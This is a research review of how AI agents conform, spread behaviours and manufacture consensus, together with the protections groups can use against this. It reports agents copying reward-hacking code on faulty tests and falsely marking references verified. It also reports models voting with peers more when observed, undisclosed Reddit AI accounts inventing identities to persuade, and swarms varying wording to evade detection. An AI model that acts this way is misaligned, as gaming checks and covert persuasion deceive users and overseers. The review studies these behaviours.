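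This hidden preference may partly explain why the size of the committed minority needed to overturn a convention varied so much between models. A minority should need fewer members to succeed when it pushes a word the group already tends towards. The paper cites estimates for human societies that also vary widely, from 30 to 40 per cent for gender conventions in corporate leadership to as little as 0.3 per cent for some changes in language and social life.

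*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) then varied the number of players. Each agent remembered its last five rounds, gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The researchers tested four models on 11 pairs of words, such as "her" and "his". Running thousands of live agents would have been too expensive, so they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for every possible memory, then simulated groups from those records. When they checked the simulations against live models, the results matched closely.

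For "White" and "African", a single GPT-4o agent with an empty memory was neutral. Groups were not, and their preference grew with their size.

| Number of agents | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that settled on "African" | 60% | 72% | 98% | 100% |

In a small group, the word that gets ahead in the first few rounds usually wins, and which word gets ahead is largely luck. In a large group, early luck averages out, so any slight bias in how the model responds to its memories decides the winner. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

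Interaction can also reverse a preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more usually settled on "gay". This is possible because an agent makes its first choice with no memory, and its reactions to later rounds may favour the other word. For example, if agents usually started with "straight" but gave it up after a mismatch more readily than they gave up "gay", each mismatch would move the group a little towards "gay". Results also differed between models. Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama groups on "his", although single agents of all four had nearly the same preference.

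Larger groups made the outcome more certain in these simulations, whereas in De Marzo's they made agreement harder. Flint and colleagues attribute the difference to what agents could see, since De Marzo's agents saw everyone and theirs saw only one partner at a time. The effect of adding agents therefore depends on how they communicate. When Flint's agents could also exchange short justifications, bias still emerged and grew with group size, but the researchers haven't yet established whether reversals also occur. Every group ran on a single model, and no word was the right answer, so the simulations can't show how often a group would abandon a correct conclusion. They do show that testing one agent is a poor way to predict how a hundred will behave together, but City St George's, Flint's university, says that safety evaluations almost always test an agent on its own.

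### Asch's experiment with models as subjects

*Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) adapted Asch's conformity experiments, which use questions with right answers, to vision models. The models saw pictures of lines, colours or dots, along with a list of answers that other participants had supposedly given, and had to choose which of two options matched a reference. They answered correctly when they saw no other answers. They became more likely to answer wrongly as the number of wrong answers on the list grew, and some came close to always following the group. Conformity among Asch's subjects stopped rising after three or four opponents, but in most models it kept rising up to ten.

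Other results resembled Asch's. When a fifth of the listed answers were correct, conformity fell markedly, and when half were correct, it almost disappeared. Models conformed much more on harder pictures. But a model's confidence in the right answer didn't reliably keep it from conforming.

A language model shown ten answers of "B" may simply be continuing the pattern. Bellina and colleagues think the effect of dissent counts against such explanations, but mixed answers break up both the pattern and the majority, so the effect fits either explanation. The researchers got better evidence by changing only who had supposedly answered. The main model they tested followed scientists, judges and police officers more than unspecified participants, and followed children and chatbots less. Models also conformed more, in some cases by nearly 60 per cent, when the others supposedly shared their assigned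 nationality or group. A shared nationality is little indication of who is better at matching colours, so this looks more like a social effect than a search for expertise.

### What "normative" can mean for a model

It isn't obvious what normative influence on a language model would mean, since a model may have no wish to be liked and won't have to face its colleagues after a meeting. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, by Bito and colleagues, avoids this problem with a behavioural definition, under which a model shows normative conformity if it votes with its peers more often in public than in secret.

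The researchers told each model that it was one of 20 people voting on whether to display an apple or a banana in a room. The instructions gave it a private preference for one fruit and reported that several peers preferred the other fruit. One sentence described either a named ballot that everyone could see or a secret ballot. The peers' opinions were the same in both versions, so they provided the same information. With four opposing peers, four of the six models switched more often in the named ballot than in the secret one.

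GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot but switched much more often when told that the vote would count in its performance review. Most models also conformed more when they expected to keep working with the same people. In the test of informational influence, five of the six models followed their peers more often when told that those peers had seen the room's walls and lighting.

The definition is useful to anyone running a group of agents, because an agent that votes differently when others can see its vote may withhold an objection the group needs. But it doesn't establish why the agent's vote changes. Models learn from human writing, in which people often go along with colleagues who are watching. Developers also train them to give answers that human evaluators like. GPT-5.1 may have taken the line about a performance review as a hint about what the person instructing it wanted.

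The distinction between compliance and conversion is even harder to apply. Asch's students had seen the lines and could privately disagree with what they said aloud. The model's "private preference" came from its instructions, and the secret ballot was a separate run, so the model didn't have to carry a settled view from one run to the other.

Bito and colleagues also compared the internal activity of a Llama model under the two kinds of influence. The changes pointed in different directions in the model's earlier layers, and the researchers suggest that different mechanisms may be involved. However, the difference in the early layers might simply reflect wording, since one comparison changed a sentence about ballots and the other changed a sentence about walls and lighting.

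Small social details can change whom agents agree with. Four of the six models agreed more often with a speaker whose earlier proposals had won support. Three also gave more support to a stranger wearing the same colour of shirt as that speaker. Rank can matter too. *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* (Burton, 2026) reports simulated conversations in which lower-status agents were more likely to follow harmful requests.

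### One agent that never moves

If most agents change their opinions easily, one that doesn't can have a large effect on the group. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) studies how malicious agents manipulate a group, using the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which members keep returning to their first opinion. According to the paper, the model closely matched how groups of language-model agents behaved in extensive experiments. idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026) presents the model as a way to work out when a few manipulated agents can spread misinformation through a whole network.

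The earlier hiring example shows why openness matters. When panel members gave their first views half the weight, the fixed agent moved the panel's average belief only from 0.3 to 0.35. Suppose AI agents replace the three people and give their first views only a fifth of the weight, which is roughly how open agents were in simulated discussions. The average then settles at 0.47, and the fixed agent's share of the final opinion rises from one eleventh to two sevenths. The fixed agent can gain this influence without better arguments, simply by being harder to move than the others.

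An agent can also have more influence when it pushes others further in a direction they already favour. Menczer (2026), in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, simulated conversations in which one model tried to make another's beliefs more extreme. Reinforcing a belief the target already held worked consistently better than promoting one it had considered unimportant, and the effect spread to related beliefs. However, the target was playing a human character, so its replies may partly reflect how the model portrays such a person.

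### How cheating spreads

Agents can copy each other's methods as well as opinions. For example, one of five agents checking applicants' references might mark a reference "verified" without opening it. If the form accepts the entry and the other agents see it in a shared log, they may do the same. The panel would then receive five reports that agree, even though no agent checked the references.

Vaid (2026) tested this kind of copying with programming problems in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each problem came with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An agent could submit correct code that failed, report the fault, or cheat. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round,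 and most of them ran on the model gpt-5.6-luna.

Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. That rate changed when agents saw a teammate's work, as these results from several of the experiments show.

| What the agent saw in the shared record | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat labelled "accepted" | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater | 68% |
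| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected all but one of 172 | 34% |

Vaid offers two explanations. Labelling a cheat as accepted may act as permission, or the cheat itself may show agents a working method they hadn't thought of. The label clearly matters, because agents copied the same code much more often when it was marked as accepted. One sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests was enough to make 30 of 68 lone agents cheat, with no example to copy. But permission can't explain why two thirds of agents copied a cheat after reading that its author had been penalised. Those agents had apparently learned from the cheat how to pass the test, and used the method despite the penalty.

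Neither explanation requires the agents to want the team's approval. Much of the effect looks like informational influence, because an "accepted" label is evidence of what the checking system will let through, though not of what is right. Some of it may still be social, since all 84 agents copied a cheat presented as a teammate's work, compared with 72 of 84 when the same code was presented as their own earlier attempt.

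The cheating habit mostly disappeared when the conversation ended. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Sherif's subjects, by contrast, kept their group's standard after they left the group.

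Vaid also placed a single persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours and no work was labelled as accepted. On one problem, cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds when honest agents stayed silent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the others 2 per cent. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The spread of cheating through a large network therefore seems to depend heavily on the task, but two problems are too few to show how.

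The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model's good record in one setting may not carry over to another.

### Whether agents are easier to sway than people

Few of these experiments gave people and agents the same test. Mingmin Feng, Eric Hitz and colleagues did so in a paper published in npj Complexity on 6 November 2026 and described in Век's *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (2026). They gave five language models the choices from two earlier experiments, in which 277 people had judged energy policies and 284 had decided whether to switch to a messaging app. The description of each choice included how many other people supported the policy or how many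 contacts already used the app. Overall, the models needed fewer examples of other people's choices than the human participants did before making the same choice.

An adoption threshold is the number of contacts who must adopt a behaviour before someone adopts it too. Even a few members with low thresholds can affect how far a behaviour spreads. Suppose each person adopts a behaviour after two contacts have, while an agent adopts it after one. A single early user isn't enough to make any person adopt it. But an agent in contact with that user will adopt it, and a person in contact with both will then adopt it too.

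Feng and colleagues simulated this process on 18 real friendship networks of American teenagers, replacing some members with agents. Across 155,520 simulations, behaviours spread more widely as the share of agents rose, and even a fairly small share made a difference. None of the teenagers interacted with an agent, and the simulations assume that people would count an agent's choice as they count a friend's, which they might not do if they knew it was an agent.

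A low threshold can also help, because an agent that joins early will pick up a good app or a sound policy sooner. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports a similar pattern outside groups. Weak cues that slightly shift people's choices had larger effects on models, and moved them towards both better and worse outcomes.

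## Manufactured agreement in online communities

The agents in Feng and colleagues' simulations spread behaviours just by adopting them early. In an online community, someone can set up AI accounts to make an opinion look more popular than it is.

Suppose the hiring panel's director reads a forum for recruiters with 10,000 members, only about 100 of whom post regularly. One operator adds 34 AI accounts, which pose as recruiters from different companies and complain that people with gaps in their work history make poor employees. The fake accounts are 0.3 per cent of the membership but about a quarter of the regular posters. The director then has to decide how much A's eight-month gap matters.

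Nobody on the forum can tell how many people are behind the accounts, so one operator's 34 accounts look like 34 recruiters with separate experience. The director, by contrast, can count the colleagues on the panel and ask each one where an opinion came from.

The forum's ranking of comments also affects what members see. Suppose it puts the comments with the most likes first, and a typical genuine comment gets five. If the fake accounts all like one another's comments, each fake comment starts with 33 likes. The first ten comments the director reads may all come from the operator, even though three quarters of the regular posters are real people.

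### The argument about AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue that AI makes this kind of deception much more powerful. Older networks of fake accounts tended to repeat the same text on a rigid schedule, which made them easy to spot. The article defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their wording, and adapt to people's responses. These agents need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

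In the proposed process, persistent AI-run accounts become established in a community and learn from its replies what works there. They seem independent because they differ in style and timing. Members who see many of these accounts agree conclude that most people hold the view, an impression called synthetic consensus. The members then adjust to what they take to be the norm. The evidence is much stronger for the early steps than for the later ones.

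| Link in the chain | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Persistent personas | Direct: investigators have found them on real platforms |
| Adaptation to replies | Partial: operators have let a model choose what accounts do, but nobody has documented a swarm that improves itself |
| Apparent independence | Partial: people often fail to recognise AI in short chats, but investigators have linked real accounts to one another |
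| Synthetic consensus | Indirect: small experiments, mostly with agents that people knew were AI |
| Shifted norms | Inferred: laboratory groups changed conventions under pressure from human confederates or simple bots |

Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms as "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms rank, moderate and earn money from posts. They cite Centola's experiment to support the last link, but players in that experiment lost money whenever they failed to match a partner, while forum members can ignore a comment or leave.

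### Awards from a bot on Reddit

Field experiments can test parts of this chain on people using a platform normally. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a stranger's approval changes what people do on the discussion site Reddit. The researchers chose recent contributions by relatively inexperienced users in 12 general-interest communities and randomly assigned 2,442 of them to nine conditions.

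In eight of the nine conditions, an account gave the contribution an award worth one dollar. The account looked like either an ordinary user or an obvious bot that introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop". Its message praised the writer's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. The ninth group received nothing.

No award significantly increased how much recipients wrote over the next 12 hours. Awards also did not increase the votes and replies that recipients' later contributions received. Recipients did notice who had sent the award, since they were more likely to reply privately to the apparent human than to the bot.

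Lottery awards from the bot seemed to backfire. Recipients made fewer contributions than people who got nothing (p = 0.027) and wrote fewer words in total (p = 0.009). But Oda and colleagues dropped their planned correction for running many tests. With eight award conditions compared to the control group, that correction would have required a p-value below about 0.006 for even the strongest result, so these differences may be due to chance.

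The experiment shows that a small compliment from one stranger doesn't make people more active. It is less informative about synthetic consensus, because each person heard once from one account, which disclosed that it was a bot and didn't promote any opinion. Oda and colleagues point out that weak influence from bots could still add up if they are numerous, persistent and well placed. They cite earlier work suggesting that covert bots may benefit from being unobtrusive, because pushier accounts put followers off.

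### The undisclosed accounts on r/changemyview

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts that argued with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit community where members post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. Members didn't know about the experiment, and the community's rules banned undisclosed AI.

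For each post, AI models wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model picked the one to publish. The researchers' short summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports the share of comments that earned a delta.

| Who wrote the comment | Earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI that saw only the post | 17% | 12 to 23% |
| AI that also had a profile of the poster | 18% | 13 to 25% |
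| AI trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5 to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2 to 3% |

A model guessed each poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, but this profile made almost no difference. The AI that had learned to write like successful members did worst, so blending in with the community doesn't seem to explain the accounts' success.

These figures are hard to use, partly because the researchers commented on 1,061 posts but discarded all but 478 because the rest were later deleted. If deletion was more common when the AI had failed to persuade, the rates are too high. However, deletions can't explain the whole gap between the AI and human rates. If the three AI conditions were equal in size, they earned about 70 deltas in total. Even if every comment on a deleted post had failed, the AI rate would be 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6 per cent,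 which is still more than twice the human rate.

The comparison with people is also uneven. The human figure includes every direct reply, even hasty ones, while the AI published the best of 16 drafts on posts that the researchers had screened for suitability. The researchers also made a fairer comparison, with experienced members who had earned at least 30 deltas. The AI with a profile had a higher success rate than 98 per cent of them.

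More seriously, the accounts used false identities. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to classify the 1,532 comments that Reddit allowed the moderators to release. The model classified 43 per cent as claiming a social, professional or personal identity, and 65 per cent as appealing to personal experience. Some posters may therefore have awarded a delta because of an invented life story rather than an argument. The released comments aren't labelled by model or condition, so nobody outside the experiment's team can check whether the false claims made them more persuasive.

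A delta doesn't show lasting persuasion either. People award deltas publicly in a community that exists to reward changes of mind, and those who post there have asked for counter-arguments. The researchers didn't report checking later what posters believed. Some members also asked how the team knew that the accounts replying to its AI belonged to people.

According to the summary, users never suggested that AI had written the comments. This is weaker evidence that the disguise worked than it seems, because members may have kept their suspicions to themselves. When the moderators revealed the experiment, they had to reassure members that discussing fake AI accounts there wouldn't break one of the community's rules. Reddit had also removed about 20 of the 33 or so accounts by then for breaking its terms of service.

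In a statement reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the moderators objected that nobody had consented and that the AI had profiled people to target them. The accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators also complained that the researchers had switched from the approved "values based arguments" to personalised ones without consulting the ethics commission again. The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

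The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher but at first defended publication, saying the study gave important insights and had minimal risks. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the researchers then decided not to publish. Outsiders therefore can't examine the full analysis.

The harm may extend beyond the people who received the comments. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether community members will still trust that they are talking to people, and whether the community can serve its purpose if they don't.

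The experiment also tested the influence of individual accounts rather than synthetic consensus. The accounts posted 1,532 comments on 1,515 threads, so nearly every poster heard from just one of them. If the results hold up, they suggest that one covert AI can be a persuasive opponent, but they don't show what happens when 30 such accounts agree.

### Operations that companies have caught

AI companies publish reports on people who misuse their models to influence the public. In 2024, OpenAI said the operations it had found hadn't reached large audiences. Ben Nimmo, the company's lead investigator, said the operators still had trouble deceiving people, even with new technology (Michigan Public, 2024).

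Operators have since given AI more to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that used Claude to write posts and decide when fake accounts should comment on, like or share real users' posts. This is the clearest documented step towards accounts that respond to a community by themselves. However, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts.

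Three later reports estimate reach using the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation has spread beyond its own accounts. Category One operations stay on one platform, and nobody else takes them up. Category Two includes operations on several platforms that also fail to spread, and Category Three includes those that show signs of reaching real audiences.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two campaigns that probably came from China. In one, operators posing as Americans blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts promoting a supposed research institute that rated countries' sovereignty. Of 36 articles sampled from the institute's website, 34 were copied from elsewhere. The remaining cases in the table come from Anthropic's *Detecting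 and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Operation | What the operators ran | Reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaigns on technology policy | Accounts with invented identities | Little or no engagement with most posts | One |
| French company selling influence | About 70 fake news sites and more than 320 accounts on X | Little engagement with most articles | Two |
| Turkish company's platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 accounts on X and a fake news site | No evidence of spread to real communities | Two |
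| Russian campaign for a supposed institute | Social media accounts and about a dozen Telegram channels | Few views for typical posts, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers for most channels | Low Three |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Content for a local radio station | Daily FM broadcasts, repeated by local news outlets | Four |

A radio station that already had listeners reached the most people, more than the operation with the most fake accounts. AI makes posts cheaper to produce, but it doesn't bring them an audience. The French company's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, most of which attracted little attention.

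The operators clearly wanted to manufacture agreement. The Malaysian platform kept new accounts active for a while before using them so that they would look real. It also let customers choose how many artificial views a politician's posts should get, and one request was for a million. In another case, a Russian state-media editor used AI to prepare stories that several outlets then repeated as if each had confirmed them independently.

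It is less clear that the agreement looked independent. The French company's sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other, which helped expose them. Schroeder and colleagues predict that a better swarm would vary its timing and wording. Such a swarm would be less likely to appear in these reports, so the poor results of the operations companies have caught don't show that every operation fails.

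The companies also see only part of what happens. Anthropic says it often detects an operation while the operators are still preparing material, and it stopped several before they could build an audience. Likes and replies don't show what silent readers concluded, and a channel's follower count doesn't show how many followers are real. The director in the forum example might never post, but could still tell the panel that most recruiters avoid people with gaps.

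### Whether autonomous swarms exist yet

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, October 2026) concluded that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. Two of its contributors, Schroeder and Kunst, had led the *Science* article that warned about swarms in January 2026, so they were not inclined to dismiss the threat.

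The assessment separates three things that people often call swarms. In AI-assisted content production, people use a model to write posts. In a managed network of synthetic personas, one centre controls many invented identities. In a true swarm, many agents hold lasting roles, coordinate, adapt and divide the work among themselves. The Chinese campaigns look like AI-assisted content production, and the Malaysian platform looks like a managed network. Anthropic's 2025 case comes closer to a true swarm because a model chose the accounts' actions, but people still ran it as a service for clients.

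Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect people and AI to run influence operations together before autonomous swarms appear. People can supply local knowledge, credibility and access to platforms, while AI supplies volume, translation and varied wording. Schroeder and colleagues cite a state-backed campaign that published more articles after adopting AI, with no detectable loss of credibility in a survey experiment.

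Manufactured agreement online could also affect people who never see it. Only 36 per cent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 per cent worldwide, but those who are online include many journalists, officials and teachers. If they mistake a set of fake accounts for public opinion, they may repeat it on the radio or in conversation, where listeners can't inspect the accounts. Corrections posted online may never reach those listeners. This is a forecast based on how news already travels, and no study has yet traced a message from fake accounts along this path.

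### What simulated campaigns can measure

Researchers can't ethically release a hostile swarm into a real community, so some build artificial ones. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a social platform with 10,000 AI "civilians". It compared 13 matched pairs of runs, with 1,000 AI operators added to one run in each pair to promote an opinion.

The operators lowered the civilians' trust in public institutions by 0.34 points on a 0-to-10 scale. In a separate set of runs, they raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 points each. All three shifts were statistically significant, which means only that the simulator produced them consistently.

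The reason is that the researchers chose the rule by which civilians change their minds. Each time a civilian sees a relevant post, their opinion moves by

Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

An AI judge rates how persuasive the post is (p), how confident it is in its reading of the post (γ) and which side the post supports (d). The simulation also sets how much the civilian trusts the source (τ), how readily they change their opinion (u), how much weight a repeated post keeps (r) and how fast opinions on the topic can change (λ).

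Suppose p is 0.6, τ is 0.5, γ is 0.9, λ is 0.1, u and r are 1, and the post argues against public institutions, so d is −1. The civilian's trust then falls by 0.027 points. If the researchers set λ to 0.2 instead, it falls by 0.054. No observation of people determines which value is right, so the size of the effect is largely the researchers' assumption.

The rule also assumes a part of the theory of synthetic consensus that needs proof. A civilian who sees the same post again moves less the second time, but ten differently worded posts from ten accounts each count in full. Civilians therefore treat the accounts as separate sources and never suspect that one operator runs them all. With positive weights, they also can't move away from a message, as people sometimes do.

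Olejnik and colleagues say that their results don't estimate real-world persuasion. However, the simulator records which operator's post reached which civilian, information that researchers can rarely see on a real platform. Researchers can also vary an assumption to see how much the results depend on it, and the simulator could generate traces of coordinated activity for testing detection software.

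### Small effects and shifting norms

There are good reasons to doubt that fake accounts change many minds. One is that most people never see them. In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, which Schroeder and colleagues cite as an example, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Another is that people who do see an argument may not be persuaded by it, as in the eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot.

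*Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes a long-standing view among researchers that identity and emotional commitments often override evidence, and that facts can even make people defend their position harder. Conversations with AI have reduced belief in conspiracy theories, which weakens that view. But those were long exchanges with people who had agreed to take part, and a short comment from a stranger is less likely to overcome such commitments.

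Schroeder and colleagues reply that the Russian operation depended on people, who are slow and expensive, and that AI can remove those limits. This answers only part of the objection, because cheaper and better-written posts still have to compete for attention, and the operations caught in 2026 mostly failed to get it.

A swarm of AI agents may not need to change anyone's private opinion to influence a group's norms. The Max Planck Society's *AI "swarms" could quietly threaten democracy* explains that the impression that everyone is saying something can shift norms even when people dispute the individual claims. A norm depends on what members think others accept, and they can misjudge that even if they are right about everything else.

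Suppose each of the recruiters' forum's 100 regular posters would mock applicants with employment gaps only after seeing at least five other members do it. Nobody starts, so the forum stays polite. If an operator adds five fake accounts that mock these applicants, all 100 regulars join in. When the operator removes the accounts, each regular still sees 99 others doing it, so the mockery continues. The forum's norm has changed, although nobody has changed their mind about these applicants.

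The example depends heavily on that threshold. If each member needed to see 50 others, five fake accounts would achieve nothing. Real members would have different thresholds, and some would object or leave. Members must also notice the accounts, so the sceptics' point about attention applies to norms too. That point may matter less in a small community, where a few dozen accounts can reach most of the active members. A platform-wide figure, such as 1 per cent of users, could hide heavy exposure in a few communities.

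Existing loyalties could help a swarm shift norms. Persuading people to abandon their side is harder than convincing them that their side has become more extreme or more willing to break a rule. They might then go along with the change to stay in good standing, which is normative influence. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from small groups and simple games.

Researchers could test the idea by privately asking members what they think and what they believe most other members think. If fake accounts changed only the second answer, and members' public behaviour changed to match it, the accounts would have shifted norms without persuading anyone. Neither Reddit experiment included these questions. An ethical version would probably need members to consent in advance to the possibility of fake accounts, but that warning could make them less willing to believe in a consensus.

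Suspicion can also harm a community. Schroeder and colleagues note that some operators may want people to discover their fake accounts, because members who have been fooled once may start to doubt real agreement too. They may also mistake real people for bots, as participants in Yan and colleagues' chats often did.

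## Protections and what is known of their effect

Each protection works against only some kinds of influence. On the hiring panel, a secret ballot would let the finance officer vote for B after both colleagues have backed A. It wouldn't help if the officer preferred A because of a false claim by the agent. Looking up the claim would correct the mistake, but it wouldn't make the officer more willing to delay a meeting. Neither step would protect the director from a forum full of fake recruiters.

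| Protection | What it acts on | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Private judgment before discussion | Pressure to agree, and gradual drift towards a repeated view | Tested against human majorities |
| Anonymous final vote | Compliance | Tested against human majorities, with a partial comparison for AI |
| Checking sources | False claims | No known test as a group rule |
| Rotating control of the agenda | Steering | No known test |
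| AI-guided reflection | Poorly prepared arguments | Tested before all-human discussions |
| AI counterarguments | Pressure on a lone dissenter | One small experiment |
| Disclosure | Hidden AI members | Indirect |
| Proof of personhood | Synthetic consensus | No known test |
| Detecting coordinated accounts | Synthetic consensus | Companies have caught real operations, but nobody knows how many they miss |
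| Platform liability | Platforms' incentive to tolerate fake accounts | No known test |

### Private judgments and secret votes

A group can ask each member to write down a judgment before seeing anyone else's, including the AI's. The best evidence that this helps is a 70-year-old experiment by Deutsch and Gerard, in which students copied far fewer of other people's errors when they had first written down their own answer, even on a sheet they later threw away. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with AI agents.

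Writing down a preference also commits people to a wrong view as firmly as to a right one. In a hidden profile, all three panel members would write "B", and might then be slower to change their minds when the team leader mentions a6. The panel could reduce this risk by having members list the facts they have read as well as their preference. The lists would also show which facts only one person has.

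Members should give their separate judgments before they consult an AI at home, not just before the meeting. In a study by Marcoccia and colleagues, participants almost never admitted ignorance once they could ask an AI. If all three members have asked the same model, their separate judgments may just be the model's answer three times.

An anonymous final vote can reduce compliance, in which people go along with a group without believing it is right, but it can't undo a real change of mind. Asch's subjects made about a third as many errors when they could write their answers down. In Venerina and colleagues' experiment, people who had faced six others often wrote a different answer from the one they had given aloud, but people who had heard only an AI seldom did. On a panel that includes an AI agent, a secret ballot would therefore mostly protect members from the pressure of colleagues who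 have sided with the agent.

Small groups can't offer much anonymity. If a panel of three splits two to one, each member of the majority knows that the dissenter is one of two people, and the discussion has probably shown which. AI agents may need secret ballots too, since four of the six models Bito and colleagues tested followed their peers more often in a named ballot.

### Checking claims and sharing control of the agenda

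In the most persuasive conditions of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and about seven were inaccurate. A panel won't look up 22 claims, but it could pick five at random. The chance that all five are accurate is

(15/22) × (14/21) × (13/20) × (12/19) × (11/18) ≈ 0.11

so the panel has an 89 per cent chance of picking at least one inaccurate claim, which would be a good reason to check the rest. If only one of the 22 claims is false, the chance of picking it is 5/22, or 23 per cent. Random checks are thus good at exposing a careless agent and poor at exposing one that lies once, when it matters. For the second kind, members should look up whichever claims would change their vote.

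Neither method detects what an agent has left out. To find that, someone has to read the file or ask what else is in it. Source checks could still help a group accept true facts that only the agent knows. The teams Zercher and colleagues studied rarely managed to use such facts.

Control of the agenda is harder to check, because an agent can steer a meeting without making any claims. If a different person sets the topics and voting order each time, no one person's habits affect every decision. But whoever has the role that day still has the same power, and rotating it among agents that run on one model may change very little. Drawing the voting order at random would do more, because no one could use the order to fix the result. In the earlier example, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each applicant would have a one in three chance of getting the job, though this isn't a good way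 to choose a colleague.

### Reflecting with an AI before the discussion

People can do more to prepare for a meeting than write down a preference. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could help them do so. 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three discussed one of three policies, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. For seven minutes beforehand, some people talked to a chatbot, some answered similar questions in writing on their own, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

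The chatbot helped people state their view and the main reason for it, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might argue. Its instructions were not to argue for either side or praise anyone's position. The groups then talked for ten minutes in a text chat with no AI present.

A language model scored the messages on seven features of good discussion, including how well people justified their views and whether they respected counterarguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video and 0.27 higher than groups that had reflected alone. Reflecting alone produced no detectable gain over the video, and it made people's positions slightly more extreme before the discussion. The chatbot's benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start.

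These scores measure how people argued. The policies had no right answers, so the experiment can't show that anyone reached a better decision. The same model, Gemma 4 31B, ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so it may have favoured the style of reasoning the chatbot encouraged. Li and colleagues did compare the scores with another model's and had people check a sample of 108 messages. They report high consistency.

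Li and colleagues also considered whether reflection might steer people. During those seven minutes, 30 per cent of the people with the chatbot changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23 per cent of those who reflected alone and 17 per cent of those who watched the video. After the discussion, people in all three conditions had moved about equally far from their first ratings (0.73, 0.76 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale), and in the same directions. The researchers conclude that the chatbot did not systematically steer anyone, but they warn that even a carefully designed neutral AI "could subtly and unintentionally steer public opinion". They call for further audits and for developers to publish their chatbots' instructions.

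The warning matters more for a panel than the averages suggest, because all three members would reflect privately with the same model. If it asked each member how they would explain A's "unexplained absence" to the rest of the team, they would all arrive with the same worry, and each might take the others' concern as confirmation. The experiment also had no AI in the discussions, so it doesn't show that reflection helps people resist one.

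### An AI that argues against the majority

A single ally made subjects in Asch's conformity experiments far more independent. Groups sometimes try to provide such an ally by appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. However, the appointed person may not believe the argument, and may harm their career by making it if the others are more senior, a risk an AI agent does not face.

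In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of using an AI to support a dissenting minority. They put 96 Koreans into 24 groups, each with three people playing senior staff and one playing a junior. The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior to prefer a bold one, and the seniors were to decide whether the junior earned a bonus. Each group held two 20-minute text chats, one about a promotion and one about choosing a contractor. The AI took part in only one of the chats, and everyone knew it was an AI.

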